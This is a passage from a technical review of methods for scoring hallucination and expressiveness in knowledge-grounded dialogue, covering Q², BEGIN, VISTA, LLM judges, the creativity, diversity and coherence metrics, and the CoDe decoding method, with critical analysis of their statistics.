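Most of the gain came from $e - c$, which on its own added 9.1 points on DialFact and 6.5 on Honovich and colleagues' data, while the added phrases contributed 3.3 and 4.2 points. Across the benchmark, about 2,700 faithful texts had an entailment score near zero, but the classifier labeled almost all of them neutral. Nearly all the texts it labeled as contradictions were unfaithful. A high probability of contradiction is therefore much better evidence of a hallucination than a low probability of entailment.

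These changes may not help on FaithDial. Its annotators would label the pancake reply a partial hallucination, because they count unsupported opinions as hallucinations. A classifier trained to ignore such opinions would agree less with their labels. The change to $e - c$ also helps less with unsupported additions, because they are neutral and score near zero, as does a faithful reply with some small talk.

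The changes didn't help on BEGIN either, and Steen and colleagues suspect a bias in the data. The early version of BEGIN they used contains replies from two models, and the one that hallucinated more also used more first-person pronouns. Rejecting replies with "I" therefore worked as a shortcut for detecting hallucinations. *TRUE* uses 836 items from this version and counts BEGIN's generic replies as inconsistent, although its own definition excludes small talk from assessment.

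### Questions and answers: Q²

Honovich and colleagues designed Q² to check the parts of a reply separately. For each reply, it works as follows:

1. A language tool marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A model writes questions to which each marked phrase is the answer.
3. A second model answers each question from the reply itself. Q² discards the question if the answer differs from the marked phrase. It also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject and those that mention "my" or "your".
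4. The same model answers the remaining questions from the snippet, or reports that the snippet has no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. Otherwise an entailment classifier compares them, with the question attached to each for context. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral result gets the token F1 of the two answers.
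6. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

One reply in the data calls coffee "very acidic", where the snippet has "slightly acidic". Q² generated the question "What is very acidic?", found no answer in the snippet and gave the question a score of 0. The reply with the swapped cuisines should fail in the same way, because the snippet doesn't mention what French cuisine influenced. For the paraphrase, the answer to "What did French cooking owe a lot to?" is "Italian food" in the reply and "Italian cuisine" in the snippet, and the classifier should accept the match. Q² would rank the two replies correctly if all its components work.

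Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 300 faithful and 300 unfaithful replies. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 86.7% of the unfaithful replies and accepted 67.9% of the faithful ones, for an accuracy of 77.3%. The entailment classifier alone flagged 83.7% but accepted only 46.8%, for an accuracy of 65.3%.

They also simulated systems in which between 5% and 25% of replies were unfaithful, and checked whether each metric ranked the systems correctly. The average Spearman correlation with the true order was 0.98 for Q², 0.92 for plain entailment, 0.88 for word overlap, 0.85 for BERTScore and 0.31 for BLEU, here computed against the snippet. Ranking simulated systems is easier than ranking real ones, because the simulated systems drew on the same pool of replies and differed mainly in the share of unfaithful ones, while real systems also differ in how much they copy.

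Q² also makes mistakes. One system replied that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue, which is where the snippet places it. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", extracted "my favorite color" as the reply's answer and got a different answer from the snippet. This was one of two questions, so the reply could score at most 0.5, which counts as unfaithful at the cut-off.

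About 20% of randomly chosen replies yielded no valid question. For these, Q² falls back on the plain entailment classifier, so a chatty system's score partly reflects that classifier's output.

Averaging also penalizes partial hallucinations only lightly. A reply with three supported answers and one invented answer scores 0.75. Dziri and colleagues suggest that this weakness explains why T5 scored as high as 75.2 after training on Wizard of Wikipedia. The rule against questions about "I" and "you" probably raises the score too, because about half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia are personal disclosures and Q² discards most of the questions that could expose them.

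### The BEGIN test of eight metrics

Dziri and colleagues built the published version of BEGIN to test metrics of this kind. They trained GPT-2, T5, DoHA and CTRL on each of Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, and collected 12,288 replies from the resulting 12 systems. Three annotators judged each reply after seeing the snippet and the previous turn, with good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7). By majority vote, 23.5% of the replies were fully attributable, 70.1% were not attributable and 6.4% were generic.

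The eight metrics were token F1, BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, Q² and a group of entailment classifiers. BARTScore scores a text using the probabilities a language model assigns to it, and BLEURT is a model trained on human quality ratings. All eight compared the reply with the snippet instead of the reference reply, because the reference replies in these datasets are often unfaithful.

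The overlap and similarity metrics gave attributable replies the highest median scores, but the score ranges overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the classes. Generic replies had a lower median than unattributable ones, so a system that says it doesn't know would score worse than one that makes something up. Q² also failed to separate generic replies from unattributable ones.

To find out what affects the metrics' scores, Dziri and colleagues divided the replies into three groups by density, the average length of the passages they copy. Across thousands of replies, every overlap and similarity metric, and Q², gave higher average scores to unattributable replies that copied heavily than to attributable replies that paraphrased. This is the same error as in the cuisine example. Q² was the only one of these metrics that still clearly separated attributable from unattributable replies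 among the paraphrases. The classifiers were also worse at recognising attributable replies that paraphrased, and usually worse at catching unattributable ones that copied.

The metrics also did worse on longer sources. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, whose sources are much longer than Wizard of Wikipedia's snippets, they gave attributable and unattributable replies nearly the same scores. One classifier's F1 on attributable replies was 10 points lower on TopicalChat than on Wizard of Wikipedia.

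The datasets differ in more than source length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. For token F1, however, a longer source necessarily lowers the highest possible score for a short reply. A 20-word reply taken entirely from a 27-word snippet scores 40/47, or 0.85. With a 271-word source, the average length for TopicalChat, it can score at most 40/291, or 0.14. Any metric with a recall component has a similar problem, which K-BP avoids.

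Dziri and colleagues report the classifiers' macro F1 over the three classes. Researchers built the AugWow and BEGIN-Adversarial training sets automatically, partly by altering facts in real replies or snippets.

| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (general entailment) | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI (dialogue consistency) | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWow | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9 | 41.1 |
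| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3 | 45.2 |

These are poor results. If the test data have the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark, a classifier that labelled every reply "not attributable" would be right about 70% of the time and get a macro F1 of about 27.5. Both DNLI classifiers have a lower macro F1 than that, and FaithCritic's accuracy of 71.6% on BEGIN would be hardly better than 70%. However, Dziri and colleagues may have tested FaithCritic on the early version of BEGIN, where the mix differs.

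The figures for MNLI and DNLI understate the classifiers' performance because the researchers treated "contradiction" as "not attributable" and "neutral" as "generic". An invented detail that the snippet doesn't mention is neutral in the ordinary sense of entailment, but a classifier that correctly labels it neutral is marked wrong because that label counts as "generic". An evaluator who only needs to know whether the snippet supports a reply can merge "not attributable" and "generic" and should see better results.

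### Claim checking: VISTA

A reply can mix supported facts, invented ones and small talk, and a single score blurs them together. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits a text into individual claims and checks each one against a source. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, adapt this idea to conversations. For each turn of the wizard, a language model goes through these steps:

1. It lists every claim in the turn as a standalone sentence. It uses the conversation to replace pronouns with names, and it includes what the turn takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about the wizard's ignorance and another about embroidery.
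2. It checks each claim against the snippet and a store of claims from earlier turns, and labels it verified or unverifiable.
3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (opinions and personal experiences) and abstention ("I don't know").
4. It adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store for later turns.

In the main tests, a turn counts as unverifiable if any of its claims is not verified. This table shows the accuracy of VISTA, FActScore and a prompted judge, each run with GPT-5 (2025) and Llama-3.1-70B (2024). AIS contains replies labelled under Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution, and FADE contains GPT-2 replies in conversations based on a knowledge graph.

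| Dataset | GPT-5: VISTA | GPT-5: FActScore | GPT-5: judge | Llama: VISTA | Llama: FActScore | Llama: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| BEGIN | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 77.4 | 53.0 | 79.0 |
| FaithDial | 79.5 | 67.0 | 64.7 | 72.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| FADE | 63.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 62.3 |

With eight models and four datasets, there are 64 comparisons between VISTA and one of the other two methods. VISTA was ahead in 62, and by the tests in the appendix 55 of these leads are statistically significant. (The main text calls all the differences significant. For GPT-5 on AIS and FaithDial, the item counts behind the tests also don't match the accuracies.)

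The comparison between VISTA and the judge is not quite fair. The datasets count unsupported opinions as errors, and so does VISTA, since it fails any turn with an out-of-scope claim. Lewis and colleagues write that the judge's prompt also covers such content, but the prompt they print covers only unsupported *factual* claims. A judge that follows it will pass "I love surfing" and be marked wrong. This probably explains much of the gap on FaithDial, where the judge based on Qwen3-32B was only 35.9% accurate.

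VISTA also benefits from worked examples, which the judge doesn't get. On FaithDial with DeepSeek-V3, VISTA's accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 55.5% for the judge. Without the examples, VISTA's accuracy fell to 70.2%. It fell to 77.2% when the model listed the claims without seeing the conversation, and stayed at 81.7% without the store of earlier claims.

Lewis and colleagues don't give the share of unfaithful turns in their FaithDial sample. If it matches FaithDial's overall figure of 71.4%, labeling every turn unfaithful would have scored higher than the GPT-5 judge and higher than FActScore with every model tested. VISTA with GPT-5 would be about eight points above that baseline.

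Three linguistics students then relabelled 227 turns, claim by claim. They disagreed with the original labels on 60 turns, including 52 originally labelled faithful in which they found unverifiable content. This content was an unsupported or contradicted factual claim in 34 cases and an opinion or expression of uncertainty in 18. Splitting a reply into claims may help people notice such content, although the students also had different instructions from the original annotators.

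VISTA with GPT-5 matched the new labels on 92.5% of the turns, but flagging every turn would have matched 83.3%. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 33 of the 418 supported claims, or 7.9%. A turn fails if any one of its claims does, so if these errors were independent, GPT-5 would wrongly flag about 28% of turns with four claims that are all supported.

VISTA's store of earlier claims can also pass errors on. The students found 213 factual claims that had no evidence. GPT-5 labelled 41 of these verified and 20 out of scope, and VISTA stores claims with either label, so 29% of the unsupported claims could become evidence for later turns.

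By the rule used in these tests, VISTA would also fail FaithDial's model reply about surfing, because it includes unsupported remarks about being a bot. Anyone who uses VISTA on FaithDial-style replies should count abstentions and out-of-scope claims separately, and the four groups make this easy. VISTA is also slow, taking between ten seconds and three minutes per FaithDial dialogue.

### Prompted judges

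Prompting a general language model to act as a judge is simpler. The evaluator gives the model the snippet, the reply and a definition of hallucination, and asks in a single call whether the reply is hallucinated. The definition is easy to change, so standards differ considerably between published judges.

Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on FaithDial. They were testing a method for reducing hallucinations by editing a model's weights, in this case those of Dream-7B, a language model that refines a whole reply over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Their prompt differs from FaithDial's standard in several ways:

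- As in HalluDial, either the snippet or the dialogue history can support a claim.
- The judge sees the reference reply but gets no instructions on how to use it.
- Broken or repetitive text counts as a hallucination, even if it makes no false claim.
- Conversational filler without factual content is allowed, and the prompt doesn't mention opinions.

Ali and colleagues report that the edit reduced the share of replies the judge flagged from 93% to 50%, while the share FaithCritic flagged fell from 92% to 74%. The gap between the two scorers therefore grew from one point to 24. One possible reason is that the edited model relied more on the conversation, which FaithCritic doesn't take as input. Another is that FaithCritic flags harmless replies. Fewer broken replies would also lower the judge's rate without making any claim more faithful. Ali and colleagues report no human check that could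 settle which explanation is right.

Their table for the full test set has different figures, with FaithCritic falling from 85.9% to 75.4%, and they do not explain the difference. In the same table, token F1 and Q² rank their method and a rival, Nullu, differently. Nullu got a higher token F1 than theirs (35.0 against 33.3) but a lower Q² (24.6 against 26.2).

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own output, uses a much more permissive prompt. A response counts as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it departs from the context when the task requires relying on it. Invented details will pass unless the judge recognises knowledge-grounded dialogue as such a task. The judge gives its explanation before its verdict, whereas the verdict comes first in Ali and colleagues' format and in the one GPT-4 used to label HalluDial.

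Few studies have measured how well current judges perform on grounded dialogue. VISTA's comparison does so for FaithDial, but with the prompt flaw described above. *SimXAI* (2026) tested a judge on conversations in which an assistant uses the output of software tools to explain another model's predictions. The judge agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on whether a reply was faithful to that output. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, so how impressive it is depends on the share of replies that were unfaithful.

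Results from other tasks suggest that the choice of judge model matters a lot. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human faithfulness labels but cost too much for the full experiment, so the researchers used Kimi, a cheaper model. They had tuned the prompt on 540 labelled examples and checked the judges on another 108. Using separate examples for the check is good practice because a prompt can overfit the examples used to tune it.

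Language models used as judges may also share a weakness with the overlap metrics. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on interpretations of what people had said. The judge gave lower scores to reasonable inferences because the source did not state them, and it gave top scores to some interpretations that stayed close to the topic but which the human raters found weak or unsupported. That task is looser than checking a reply against a snippet, so the problem may be smaller on FaithDial. An evaluator can test this by writing a few dozen pairs like the two replies about French cuisine and counting how often the judge passes the near-copy or flags the paraphrase.

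## Scoring expressiveness

A system that replies to every message by repeating the snippet word for word is perfectly faithful. It gets full marks on Token F1 and K-BP, and a sound entailment classifier should accept everything it writes. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a system to set the top of its faithfulness scale. But copying the snippet can leave a question unanswered, as when a seeker asks whether the wizard surfs and gets an encyclopedia's definition of surfing.

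Systems tuned for faithfulness can drift in this direction. In Dziri and colleagues' human evaluation, T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies, and a version with CTRL's control tokens did so in 44.2%. The version with the tokens looks better on hallucination rate alone, but on a scale of 1 to 4, raters scored it a full point lower for cooperativeness (1.97 against 2.97) and about as much lower for abstractiveness (0.92 against 1.95). (An average of 0.92 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so either raters could give a zero or the figure is a misprint.)

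### Two definitions

Yang and colleagues call the missing quality expressiveness and divide it into three parts, each with its own automatic metric. FaithDial's human raters scored similar qualities.

| Part of expressiveness | Automatic metric | Closest FaithDial rating |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware interaction: the reply fits the conversation and engages the user | Coherence (COH) | Cooperativeness, engagingness |
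| Natural knowledge integration: the reply works in relevant information instead of copying the source | Creativity (CRE) | Abstractiveness |
| Linguistic diversity: the wording varies and avoids formulas | Diversity (DIV) | None |

In FaithDial, a cooperative reply is coherent with the previous turn and isn't misleading or unhelpful. An engaging reply prompts the seeker to keep talking, and an abstractive one reuses the source's information in a new way. Raters don't score diversity, probably because they see one reply at a time and can't tell from a single "did you know" that a system opens half its replies that way.

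A model can score higher on one of these qualities and lower on another. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial was rated higher than T5 trained on TopicalChat itself for abstractiveness (3.44 against 2.01), but lower for cooperativeness (3.07 against 3.53) and engagingness (2.20 against 2.56).

The raters scored these qualities only for replies they had already judged faithful. For T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, this excluded more than half of the replies, including all the chatty ones with invented experiences, which may have been the most engaging. The ratings therefore describe how expressive a system is when it is faithful. When two systems have very different hallucination rates, differences in their ratings may partly reflect the different kinds of reply being scored.

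### Coverage, density and the creativity score

The creativity metric uses two measures from research on summaries. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) compare a summary with its source by scanning the summary from its first word. At each position, they find the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the source, mark it as a copied fragment and continue after it. If a word doesn't appear in the source, they count it as new and move to the next.

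For a reply $y$ of $|y|$ words, with $\mathcal{F}$ as the collection of fragments it shares with the snippet,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|^2 .$$

Density is the average, over all words in the text, of the length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is 0.7 and its density is (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5.

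Yang and colleagues define creativity in their appendix as

$$\text{CRE} = \frac{\text{coverage}}{\sqrt{\text{density}}} .$$

High coverage is meant to show that the reply uses a lot of the knowledge, and low density that it doesn't copy long passages. The square root puts the two measures on the same scale. But it also makes them cancel out in the cases that matter most, as these ten-word replies show.

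| Ten-word reply | Coverage | Density | CRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one run of eight words | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.316 |
| Shares a single word with the snippet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.316 |
| Copies all ten words in order | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.316 |
| Copies runs of three and four words | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.443 |
| Takes all ten words from the snippet but scrambles them | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

Copying the source and ignoring it get the same score. This holds for any reply with exactly one fragment, because the fragment's length $f$ drops out:

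$$\frac{f/|y|}{\sqrt{f^2/|y|}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|y|}} .$$

With $r$ fragments, CRE is at most $\sqrt{r/|y|}$, with equality when all the fragments are equally long. So CRE mostly measures how many pieces of the snippet's wording a reply contains for its length. A reply gets a perfect score only if every word comes from the snippet and no two adjacent words are adjacent in the snippet, which in practice makes the reply incoherent.

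The two replies about French cuisine from the previous section show the problem in a less extreme form. The false near-copy swaps the two cuisines, which breaks the snippet into five short fragments, and its CRE is 0.69. The faithful paraphrase shares only the words "French" and "Italian" with the snippet, and its CRE is 0.45.

Yang and colleagues give a real example in which a seeker enjoys volunteering at a nursing home, and the snippet describes the short-term care such homes provide. Nucleus sampling, which picks words partly at random, produced "Great to hear that you're interested in volunteering at a nursing home!" The reply conveys nothing from the snippet, but it shares the words "a" and "nursing" and so gets a CRE of 0.41. Another method's reply conveys the information, mostly in the snippet's own words, and gets about 0.30.

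CRE has two smaller problems. Longer replies tend to score lower. For example, a reply with one fragment scores 0.45 if it is five words long and 0.22 if it is 20 words long. Also, a reply that shares no words with the snippet has a CRE of 0/0, so whoever runs the metric has to choose a value for it.

It is better to report coverage and density separately, because a copied reply has high values for both, a reply that ignores the snippet has low values for both, and a good paraphrase usually has moderate coverage and low density. Yang and colleagues plot the two measures this way for three methods, and these plots are better evidence about copying than their CRE scores. Neither measure can replace a faithfulness check because, as Grusky and colleagues warn, a writer can rearrange a source's words to express ideas that the source doesn't contain.

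### Diversity and coherence

Distinct-$n$ is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of such sequences. Diversity is the geometric mean of the first four:

$$\text{DIV} = \left(\text{Distinct-1} \times \text{Distinct-2} \times \text{Distinct-3} \times \text{Distinct-4}\right)^{1/4} .$$

A single short reply rarely repeats itself, so it would score close to 100%. The published scores are mostly between 30% and 40%, which suggests that Yang and colleagues pooled all the replies in a test set. Pooling makes sense because the score then drops when a system keeps using the same phrases.

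But it also makes the metric sensitive to length. Suppose system A writes 1,000 replies of ten words and uses 2,000 different words, for a Distinct-1 of 0.20. System B writes the same replies but adds ten words to each, which brings in a total of 800 different words that A never uses. B has the larger vocabulary, but its Distinct-1 is 2,800/20,000 = 0.14. Common words such as "the" recur however varied the writing is, so a system can raise its DIV just by writing less. Yang and colleagues limited replies to 50 words but do not report average lengths, so it is unclear how much length affected their comparison. An evaluator can avoid the problem by computing DIV on the same number of words from every system.

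DIV also depends on the test conversations. With the same model and method, it was 31.5 on the part of Wizard of Wikipedia's test data whose topics also occur in training, and 22.4 on the part with new topics. The two parts are almost equal in size, but the second probably covers fewer topics, so the same words come up more often. DIV scores are therefore only comparable on the same test set. An invented name or date also raises the score, because any rare word does.

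Coherence compares the conversation $x$ with the reply $y$:

$$\text{COH} = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert\, \lVert e(y) \rVert},$$

where $e$ is a vector from SimCSE, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The obvious weakness is that a text is most similar to itself. If the conversation so far consists of "Do you surf?", the reply "Do you surf?" gets the maximum score of 1. With a longer history, repeating the last message would score less than 1 but probably still quite high. The nucleus reply about the nursing home is mostly an echo of this kind. A short, correct answer such as "Since 1983" may share little with the question and score low.

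Researchers have built data to test for this weakness. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) introduced irrelevant replies that share many words with the conversation. *DRE* (2025) has similar data for TopicalChat, with five suitable and five unsuitable replies for each of 2,000 test conversations. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) covers four ways to attack a metric, including repeating the conversation. If COH scored the suitable and unsuitable replies about equally, it would be measuring whether a reply stays on topic rather than whether it answers.

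### The trade-off between decoding methods

Yang and colleagues developed these metrics to test collaborative decoding, or CoDe. A decoding method determines how a system picks each token from the probabilities that a language model computes, so it can change a system's behaviour without retraining the model. CoDe runs the model twice for every token, once with the snippet and once without. The idea is that the run without the snippet contributes natural conversational phrasing and the run with it contributes the facts. CoDe mixes the raw scores (logits) from the two runs:

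$$\alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{with}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\delta\, C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}} + \delta\, C_{\text{with}}} .$$

$C$ is the model's confidence in each run, which is high when one token is much more probable than the rest. The factor $\delta$ is 3 when the two runs agree completely and grows as they diverge, so conflicts shift the weight towards the snippet. When confidence is equal in both runs, $\alpha$ is at least 0.75. CoDe then reranks the four best tokens, favouring those that resemble the snippet's tokens or for which the model attends strongly to the snippet. It always picks the top-ranked token.

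In the main test, Yang and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other methods on FaithDial's test set, using Llama-2-7B. They gave the model the correct snippet for every turn and three worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the results over three sets of examples. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search tracks several candidate replies at once. Top-k sampling draws at random from the 50 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling from the smallest group with a combined probability of 90%. Factual-nucleus sampling varies the randomness over the course of a reply. Contrastive search and FECS penalise repetition, and FECS also favours the source. Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with those of a weaker model, and DoLa compares them with those of the model's own earlier layers. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model with and without the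 snippet, as CoDe does, but exaggerates the difference between the two sets of predictions instead of blending them.

| Method | Average | DIV | COH | CRE | F-Critic | H-Judge | K-BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.2 | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 86.9 | 60.9 |
| Beam search | 49.9 | 30.8 | 57.6 | 25.6 | 31.3 | 89.3 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive search | 48.7 | 33.9 | 55.4 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 83.2 | 58.7 |
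| FECS | 50.1 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 63.5 |
| Top-k | 47.0 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 | 21.8 | 75.3 | 56.8 |
| Nucleus | 47.9 | 35.6 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 23.4 | 79.7 | 57.4 |
| Factual-nucleus | 48.2 | 34.1 | 57.3 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 82.0 | 58.6 |
| Contrastive decoding | 46.3 | 35.0 | 55.9 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 76.2 | 57.0 |
| DoLa | 50.2 | 32.8 | 56.2 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 87.3 | 61.2 |
| CAD | 48.9 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 32.1 | 90.4 | 67.0 |
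| CoDe | 52.2 | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 90.8 | 67.0 |

Top-k sampling has the highest diversity and creativity and the lowest scores on all three faithfulness metrics. CAD is close to the opposite. Across the ten older methods, the correlation between the average of the three expressiveness scores and the average of the three faithfulness scores is about −0.84.

The metrics themselves create some of this opposition. K-BP rises when a reply copies the snippet, and CRE usually falls when the copied passages are long, so a method that copies more tends to score better on K-BP and worse on CRE, regardless of what readers think of its replies. But that doesn't explain why H-Judge, the retrained version of HalluJudge, passes 75.3% of top-k's replies and 90.8% of CoDe's. Top-k samples randomly, so it sometimes picks an improbable token, which in a reply about facts may well be a wrong name or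 number.

### What the average hides

CoDe has the best overall average by two points, but its separate averages for faithfulness and expressiveness support a weaker claim than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it breaks the trade-off. It ranks first for faithfulness with 63.4, just ahead of CAD with 63.2, but fourth for expressiveness with 41.0, behind all three random sampling methods (42.6, 42.4 and 41.4). On creativity alone, it ranks eighth of eleven, marginally below greedy decoding. Its main advantage is over CAD, which is almost as faithful but averages only 34.6 for expressiveness.

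CoDe shows the same trade-off when its reranking step is removed. Its creativity score rises from 29.9 to 33.9, but the share of its replies that H-Judge passes falls from 90.8% to 85.5%. This is still a better combination than nucleus sampling achieves, so CoDe seems to reduce the trade-off but not eliminate it.

Ranking methods by the overall average also gives H-Judge much more influence than COH, because H-Judge scores vary by 15.5 points between methods and COH scores by only 4.8. F-Critic and H-Judge are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but for most methods one is around 30 and the other is between 80 and 90, so their average has no clear meaning.

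The most serious problem is that a system could probably win by copying the snippet every time. Its K-BP would be 100, and with snippets of about 27 words its CRE would be about 19. If its other four scores matched CAD's, its average would be about 54, compared with 52.2 for CoDe. Exact copies should score higher than CAD on F-Critic and H-Judge, which would raise the average further. An evaluator can guard against this by including a copying system in the results table and reporting faithfulness and expressiveness separately.

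### GPT-4.1's ratings and human preferences

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate replies from five of the methods on a random sample of 200 FaithDial test turns, though their appendix gives the judge as GPT-4o. The judge wrote a short explanation and then gave a score from 1 to 5 for each of six qualities: naturalness, coherence, informativeness, creativity, faithfulness and factuality. Yang and colleagues report that CoDe did best overall.

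For the human comparison, five annotators saw pairs of replies for 200 test turns and chose the better one or called them similar. On creativity, they preferred CoDe to greedy decoding 1.25 times as often as the reverse, and the ratio against CAD was 5.5. On naturalness, the ratios were 1.5 against greedy decoding and 1.9 against nucleus sampling. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.5 and 0.7.

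Ratios like these leave out ties and look larger than the equivalent percentages. When annotators expressed a preference, they chose CoDe for creativity about 56% of the time against greedy decoding and 85% against CAD, and 60% and 66% of the time in the two naturalness comparisons. Yang and colleagues report significance at the 5% level. A 56 to 44 split on 200 turns would not reach that level, so they presumably counted each annotator's vote separately, although votes on the same pair are not independent. An evaluator needs about 200 independent comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60 to 40, and about 540 for one of 56 to 44.

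"Creativity" also means something different in each part of the study. CRE counts shared fragments, while GPT-4.1's criterion was varied use of the knowledge instead of mechanical copying. The annotators chose the reply that "delivers knowledge interestingly and encourages you to keep interacting", which is closer to FaithDial's engagingness, so it is unsurprising that they slightly preferred CoDe to greedy decoding although the two have almost identical CRE scores.

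The naturalness result is more of a problem for the automatic metrics. Annotators found CoDe's replies more natural than nucleus sampling's by about two to one, but nucleus sampling has a higher CRE and an equal or higher DIV. Apparently, random choices make text more varied without making it sound more natural. The annotators may also have marked down replies with obvious errors on naturalness, since they judged faithfulness on the same form.

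### Earlier evidence, and newer models

Studies of older models had already found the trade-off. Chawla and colleagues trained a small T5 model on Wizard of Wikipedia. When they hid words of the conversation from it, its replies scored higher for attribution to the source and lower for specificity, which measures how well a reply fits what the other person has just said. Hiding words of the source had the opposite effect.

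Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the randomness of sampling in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. More randomness led to more varied replies with less copying, but FaithCritic classified fewer of them as faithful. They scored each method by combining the share of replies classified as faithful with Distinct-2. They call this a harmonic mean, but the published numbers match a geometric mean. Either mean penalises a gap between the two measures more than a plain average does. A system can still win by copying, because Distinct-2 measures how varied the wording is, regardless of whether it comes from the model or from Wikipedia.

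The trade-off doesn't apply to every change in method. In the same paper's results on FaithDial, beam search scored higher than greedy decoding on faithfulness (46.2% against 36.5%) and was slightly more diverse. Among the T5 models that Dziri and colleagues tested, the one that also learned to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones had the lowest hallucination rate (19.9%) and the best ratings for cooperativeness (3.79), abstractiveness (2.92) and engagingness (2.60).

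How much random sampling worsens responses also varies greatly between models. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their FaithDial test with five other models, released in 2023 and 2024.

| Model | H-Judge, greedy | H-Judge, top-k | CRE, greedy | CRE, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86.9 | 75.3 | 30.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 90.5 | 85.4 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 87.0 | 41.3 | 46.8 |
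| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 91.5 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.9 | 91.6 | 39.3 | 43.8 |

Switching from greedy decoding to top-k sampling lowered Llama-2-7B's H-Judge score by 11.6 points, but lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's by only 0.3. A stronger model probably gives wrong tokens such low probabilities that sampling rarely picks them. CoDe accordingly helped Qwen-2.5-14B only slightly, averaging 41.3 over ten metrics, compared with 40.8 for greedy decoding and 41.0 for top-k. The sharp trade-off in the main results therefore applies largely to an old, small model. Current models are far stronger than any of these, so the choice of decoding method may matter little for them. They could still copy too much or chat too freely for other reasons, such as their training or instructions.

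### How well automatic scores match human ratings

No published study has checked DIV, COH and CRE against human ratings on FaithDial the way some faithfulness metrics have been checked. The best evidence about automatic scores for similar qualities comes from TopicalChat. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected six replies to each of 60 conversations, four from a small language model and two from people. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, with three scoring each one from 1 to 3 for how natural and how interesting it was.

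The USR metric estimates naturalness by hiding each word of a reply in turn and measuring the probability a language model assigns to that word. For interestingness, it uses a classifier trained to distinguish the real next reply from a random one. A bland reply fits almost any conversation, so the classifier can't give it a high probability of being the real one.

Later researchers replaced these trained components with prompts. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score the replies directly. *ChatEval* (2023) compared a single GPT-4 judge with several that debate before scoring. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The rows may not cover the same replies, because Mehri and Eskenazi left out the original human replies when they tested metrics.

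| Scorer | Natural | Interesting or engaging |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater against another | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore with the reference reply | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Best component of USR | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ChatEval, one GPT-4 judge | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| ChatEval, several GPT-4 judges | 0.63 | 0.77 |

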